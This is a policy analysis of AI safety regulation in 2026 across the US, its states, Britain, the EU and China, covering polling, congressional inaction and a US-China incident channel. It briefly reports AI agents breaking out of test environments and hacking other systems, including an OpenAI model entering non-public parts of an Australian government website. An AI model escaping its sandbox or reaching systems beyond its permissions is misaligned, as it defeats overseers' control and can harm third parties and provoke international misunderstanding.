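House Speaker Mike Johnson came closest to repeating President Trump, who had just called fears of AI wiping out humanity a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In mid-September, Johnson said that those fears were overstated, that companies could "self-police", and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

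Other Republicans did not accept the "hoax" claim. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, rejected the claim, though he still wanted regulation to begin with the industry. Hawley called for mandatory testing before release. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was still working on a bill with Klobuchar.

The argument about China had much wider appeal, including among Democrats who wanted strict rules. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) summarises the Colorado senator's position as racing China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are regulated. Cruz, by contrast, saw the race as a reason to limit regulation. Members who agreed that the United States must stay ahead could therefore still vote differently on a safety rule.

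### California, New York and Illinois

State governors had weighed safety against competitiveness before Trump returned to office. In September 2024, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, not to release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and to undergo independent audits every year.

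Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not say the risk was exaggerated. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against holding back useful innovation.

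A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. It applies to models above the same computing threshold, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue must follow the safety plans they publish. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, and a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

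New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to a November 2026 article by The Paypers, a financial news site. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois restored one of the duties that California had dropped. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety policies, so a company with weak policies could pass. The bill received nearly unanimous support from legislators of both parties, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying Illinois is "pretty independent".

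Trump's December 2025 order does not seem to have discouraged other states either. By June 2026 state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and some of the sponsors were Republicans. ABC News found no sign that the administration had by then sued a state over its AI law or withheld money. The threat did not stop these laws, but that is weak evidence of what a lawsuit would do.

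None of the three states limits how capable a model can be or requires a company to get permission before releasing one. In that respect Newsom's caution prevailed, and the result is close to what some free-market conservatives accept. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

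Congress's June draft also borrowed from state law, using California's revenue threshold and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. In its favour, its daily fines could have been much heavier than California's. States that accepted pre-emption would have given up their freedom to go further in return for stronger enforcement of roughly what they already required.

### What voters want

Public opinion was mostly against the president. In October 2026, AP-NORC published a poll headlined "Most adults think AI is developing too fast". A Reuters poll that month found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

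Such polls measure whether people want protection, but not what they would give up for it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring a trade-off. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. In a conjoint experiment, each person compared pairs of invented policies whose features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each feature affected the choice. The policies put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and operated either nationally or internationally.

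People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that didn't, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. That was about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, the reverse of what Trump offered them, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

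Left-right ideology did not affect these preferences, but Lundgren and Tallberg tested this across all seven countries together, so the combined result could hide a gap between American Democrats and Republicans. The policies also concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and nobody had to choose between a safer model and keeping a lead over China. The experiment is good evidence that Americans value safety over innovation in general, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to Cruz's argument.

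Older surveys of local officials do break down their results by party. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties narrowed from 32 points to 16.

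The officials' party affected their views on policy more than their expectations of what AI would do, so a Republican could expect the same harms as a Democrat and still want fewer rules. The surveys predate Trump's return to office and his attacks on the warnings, so they don't measure officials' current views, but they show that Republican officials did not start out firmly opposed to regulation.

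### Would a president's dismissal change minds?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a politician's dismissal of AI risk, or the message that America is racing China, changes support for safety rules. The closest is a 2018 experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They showed Americans short messages about AI and China, then asked about military investment and cooperation. A nationalist message had little effect, while one about the dangers of an arms race reduced support for investing more in military AI. But they did not ask about safety rules, and America's relations with China have since worsened.

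Research on party cues, the signals voters take from politicians they trust, predicts that Trump's dismissal would have some effect on Republicans. In a 2017 survey, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told was his. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that, once an issue divides the parties, people rely more on their party's leaders and less on the substance of the arguments.

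AI was not yet such an issue in autumn 2026. A Republican who heard Trump call the danger a hoax could also hear Hawley demand mandatory tests, and mixed signals usually weaken a cue. Even a strong effect might not change the majority view. If Republicans are a third of the electorate and a dismissal cut their support for a rule by 15 points, total support would fall by only five points, assuming nobody else changed their mind. The effect could be much larger in Republican primaries, where only committed party voters take part, and members of Congress have good reason to worry about those contests.

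An inexpensive experiment could measure this. Researchers could randomly show people Trump's "hoax" statement, his warning about losing to China, both or neither, then ask how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether developers should have to give the government access to a model 45 days before release. If the China message reduced support for the rule but didn't change people's estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, it would be persuading them that the risk is worth running. If the "hoax" message worked, it should lower those estimates.

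### Why Congress did not act

Trump's opposition can explain only part of the federal inaction. It fits Johnson's behaviour well, since a leader has little reason to spend time on a bill the president might veto. It does not explain why Congress also rejected the moratorium the administration had wanted, or why talks between Cruz and Klobuchar broke down before any bill reached Trump's desk.

Another explanation is money. In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Based on these early sums, which are not totals for the election, opponents of strict rules had an advantage of about five to one. Money may have made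 members cautious, but this is hard to detect because a bill that never gets a hearing leaves no votes to study. Lobbying cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the industry had lobbied for the moratorium and lost 99–1.

Disputes over who should be in charge also slowed legislation. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, and the various bills would have given power to three different departments. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of his talks with Klobuchar. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a special committee to coordinate the work. But Congress has often overcome such disputes when its leaders wanted a bill.

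The dispute over pre-emption better explains the lack of a compromise. Cruz insisted that a federal standard deal with state laws, while Cantwell opposed pre-emption if the federal standard was weak. Both positions allow, in principle, for strong federal rules that replace state ones. The June draft took this approach but satisfied neither side, and safety groups attacked Trahan for conceding too much. The dispute began long before the warnings of September 2026 and would have made a law difficult to pass even if every member had agreed on the size of the risk.

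The approaching midterms then left Congress no time to act. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy thought a broad AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably for the rest of the year. The House left for a six-week recess. These explanations are compatible, but the evidence fits the view that Congress could not agree on pre-emption and that its Republican leaders felt no pressure from the president to try harder.

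### After the midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November. More than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to NBC exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. That figure does not measure how many voted because of concern about catastrophic risk. It combines AI with data centres, which many voters oppose because of electricity bills. A voter who wanted more AI could also have given the same answer.

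AI safety then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Hickenlooper asked Chuck Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" that included outside evaluation of models and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would go further than any bill in the table or Amodei's proposed speed limit.

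Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, developer liability and a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also wanted stronger export controls, so he too combined safety rules with competition against China. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly. In the House, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

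The new majorities can hold hearings without Trump's consent, and hearings may have an effect sooner than any bill. In October, Democratic committee leaders asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases in which their AI tools took unintended actions. From January, Democrats will control the committees and can compel testimony, which could produce the missing figures on how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Hickok and Rotenberg want the hearings to be public, because Schumer conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023.

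Passing a law is harder. Senator Hickenlooper's office said that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. They would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 to reach the 67 needed to override a veto if every senator voted. An override would also need a two-thirds majority in the House. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which would make a veto harder to justify. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate", partly because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

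The next Congress will make it easier to distinguish between the explanations for inaction. If a testing bill that doesn't pre-empt state laws gets 60 votes in the Senate and Trump vetoes it, his opposition will have been decisive. If Republicans block the bill but would accept the same tests in exchange for pre-emption, the dispute over state laws will have mattered more.

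## How Britain, the EU and China weighed safety against competitiveness

American politicians argue about how much of their country's lead in AI to risk for safety. Britain and the European Union have no lead to lose, and China is trying to catch up, but leaders in all three have also worried that safety rules would hold them back. All three accepted the warnings about advanced AI early on. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident.

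### Britain

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who hosted the summit, warned a few days beforehand that in the most extreme and unlikely cases people could lose control of AI completely, but said nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models but refused to "rush to regulate", because he doubted anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand. The institute could therefore test a model before release only if its developer agreed.

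Three months later, in February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee told the government that it had become too preoccupied with a narrow view of AI safety and that Britain risked missing an AI "goldrush". The committee called apocalyptic fears for human existence exaggerated. It considered existential risks almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly unlikely to within ten.

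The second judgement is less reassuring than it sounds. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of 80% to 90%. If the committee meant the same, it left a 10% to 20% chance of an existential risk materialising within a decade, about what Hubinger and Hinton have suggested. The committee probably had a smaller figure in mind, but people can use similar odds to support opposite messages.

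The committee also called for mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, which was more than Sunak had proposed. It thought a disaster that killed thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out.

Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Its tone changed early in 2025. In January the prime minister, Keir Starmer, adopted a plan to spread AI through the economy. On 11 February, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about 60 countries, including China, supported. Three days later, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

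Neither decision shows that ministers had stopped believing in the danger. British officials complained that the Paris declaration contained too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice, whereas Vance objected at the same summit to too much talk of safety. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name, he said that the institute's work "won't change". It would not focus on bias or free speech, but it would continue to study cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2026 it was still testing the most capable American and Chinese models.

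Britain kept the part of its policy that companies had already agreed to but set aside the promised law, which would have bound them. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the law to stay in line with the Trump administration and because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June they had put it off for at least another year, and it does not appear to have passed since.

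### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Two months later, France, Germany and Italy tried unsuccessfully to leave the regulation of the most capable models to codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as France's Mistral. Under the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations generally have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that helps them comply lists loss of control as one of those risks.

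Competitiveness had more influence on the rest of the EU's AI policy. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind economically. He noted that about 70% of the foundation models developed since 2017, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, came from the United States. He complained that complicated and overlapping rules held companies back, especially small ones, but he did not call AI's dangers exaggerated. A year later, he proposed pausing the AI Act's next stage, which covered "high-risk" systems, until officials better understood its drawbacks.

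In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, saying that agreement on it was unlikely. In November 2025, it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. According to Tanner and colleagues, the EU has since adopted a 16-month delay, which moves the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August 2026.

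The AI Act's "high-risk" category includes systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. By postponing the rules for these systems, the EU delayed protection against present harms while keeping its rules on catastrophic ones. The Commission's reasons were competitiveness and unfinished standards, not extinction risk, though critics who call extinction warnings a distraction might see the delay as proof that they are right.

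The frontier rules probably survived partly because they fall mainly on foreign companies. American developers have to follow them to sell in Europe, so the rules put few European firms at a disadvantage. The high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of European businesses that make or use ordinary software.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company earning $65 billion a year, as Anthropic was by September, the maximum fine would be nearly $2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

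Constantin reported that the Commission called for global rules in September, shortly before Trump met Xi. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their agents had broken out of tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model's release. The exemption does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, but the companies had meant their tests to stay inside a simulation.

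### China

Xi Jinping's government has called for AI to remain under human control since October 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative. In April 2025, Xi told the Communist Party's leaders that AI brought unprecedented risks and asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems. At the White House in September 2026, he said that China and the United States had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

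China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. In practice, Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market, a power that Trump's June order expressly does not create.

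But the assessment mostly tests for other dangers. A technical standard issued in 2024 lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It requires companies to draw up at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking, which helps explain why a DeepSeek model could be on sale in China yet do so badly in the American government's tests of its safeguards.

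Chinese regulators have made concessions to industry too. Their draft rules of April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final rules only required companies to take steps to improve its accuracy, and exempted research and products not available to the Chinese public. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not.

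China relies on voluntary measures for catastrophic risks, much as the United States does, and has not yet made Xi's aim of human control a legal duty for the companies that build AI models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments. A government-backed framework published in September 2025 covers loss of control but imposes no requirements. Companies' behaviour varies widely. Moonshot deliberately reduced its newest model's hacking ability, but by Anthropic's count most leading Chinese laboratories had published no safety test results as of 2025.

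### From Bletchley to Geneva

International summits gradually focused less on catastrophic risks. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The Paris declaration nine months later was mainly about access, sustainability and jobs.

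Meetings about AI were frequent by summer 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe a G7 summit in France where AI executives had lunch with the leaders and the discussion covered incident sharing, supply chains and infrastructure. The leaders' final texts did not mention the G7's scheme for companies to report how they manage AI risks.

In July the United Nations brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first global dialogue on AI governance. Organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. For many of these governments, falling behind probably means having no computers or trained staff of their own, rather than losing a race to superintelligence.

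China and the United States, the two largest AI powers, were also gathering supporters. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure supplies of chips and minerals, even as it prepared to enforce rules that the White House dislikes.

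### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an agreement to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither version requires either country to test, limit or delay a model.

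The two governments had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the American presidency changed hands, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Trump and Xi agreed to start talks again when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

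The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The two countries wanted different things from the talks. Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the subject for Trump, wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, while China sought technical rather than political discussions.

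Incidents in 2026 show why a US-China channel could be useful. OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the website had belonged to the Chinese government, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

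But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. Nobody has said, for example, whether discoveries like the weaknesses in cryptography that American companies announced in December count as incidents. A government that could exploit such a weakness has a reason not to report it.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take encouragement from the two countries' long-running talks on preventing military accidents at sea, arguing that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. These arrangements are also fragile. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until April 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese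 balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and later of any "major military operation", a phrase that might not cover a drone choosing its own target. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI safety and human control, but did not mention a military agreement.

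The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the two leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said keeping the technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that because both countries value AI for competition, it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

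So rivalry does not rule out all cooperation. China kept talking even as the United States tightened its chip controls, although Kyle Chan of Brookings had warned that such controls made China reluctant to discuss safety. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. The September agreement is a small example of such cooperation.

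The agreement is much weaker evidence about whether the two countries could slow down together. Either country can warn the other about an accident without giving up much, and the warning can benefit both, whereas a slowdown would require each to give up progress and check that the other had done the same. Someone who thinks China would never accept a slowdown can therefore welcome the channel without changing their mind. The agreement would be stronger evidence against that view if the two governments began to share test results or let each other check that a promise had been kept.

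### Whether words or policy changed first

The order differs between governments, and within the EU and China it depends on the kind of rule.

| Policy | Change of language | Change of policy | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's promised AI law | January and February 2025, towards growth and security | Delay reported in February 2025 | Language, by weeks |
| EU rules on liability and high-risk uses | Draghi's report, September 2024 | Directive dropped in February 2025, delay proposed that November | Language, by 5 and 14 months |
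| EU rules on frontier models | Von der Leyen's extinction warning, September 2023 | Parliament backed early rules in June 2023, final law in force from August 2024 | Policy was already under way |
| Chinese rules on public chatbots | Call for human control, October 2023 | Rules in force from August 2023 | Policy, by two months |
| Chinese rules on loss of control | The same call | No binding duty found by December 2026 | Language, with no law yet |

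In both Britain and the EU, leaders began to talk more about growth before they weakened or delayed rules. In Britain, the gap was too short to show that the change in tone led to the delay, since ministers may have decided to delay the law before they changed their tone in public. In the EU, Draghi's report came long enough before the delays to have influenced them, and the Commission openly used it as a guide. But unfinished standards would have been a reason for delay even without the report.

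Leaders in Britain and the EU dropped or postponed rules because of the expected costs, and they did not rely on claiming that the danger was small. The Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated, but it also wanted mandatory tests, and the ministers who shelved Britain's law did not repeat its claim of exaggeration. Draghi argued that the rules burdened business. Officials in both places still continued to prepare for catastrophic risks.
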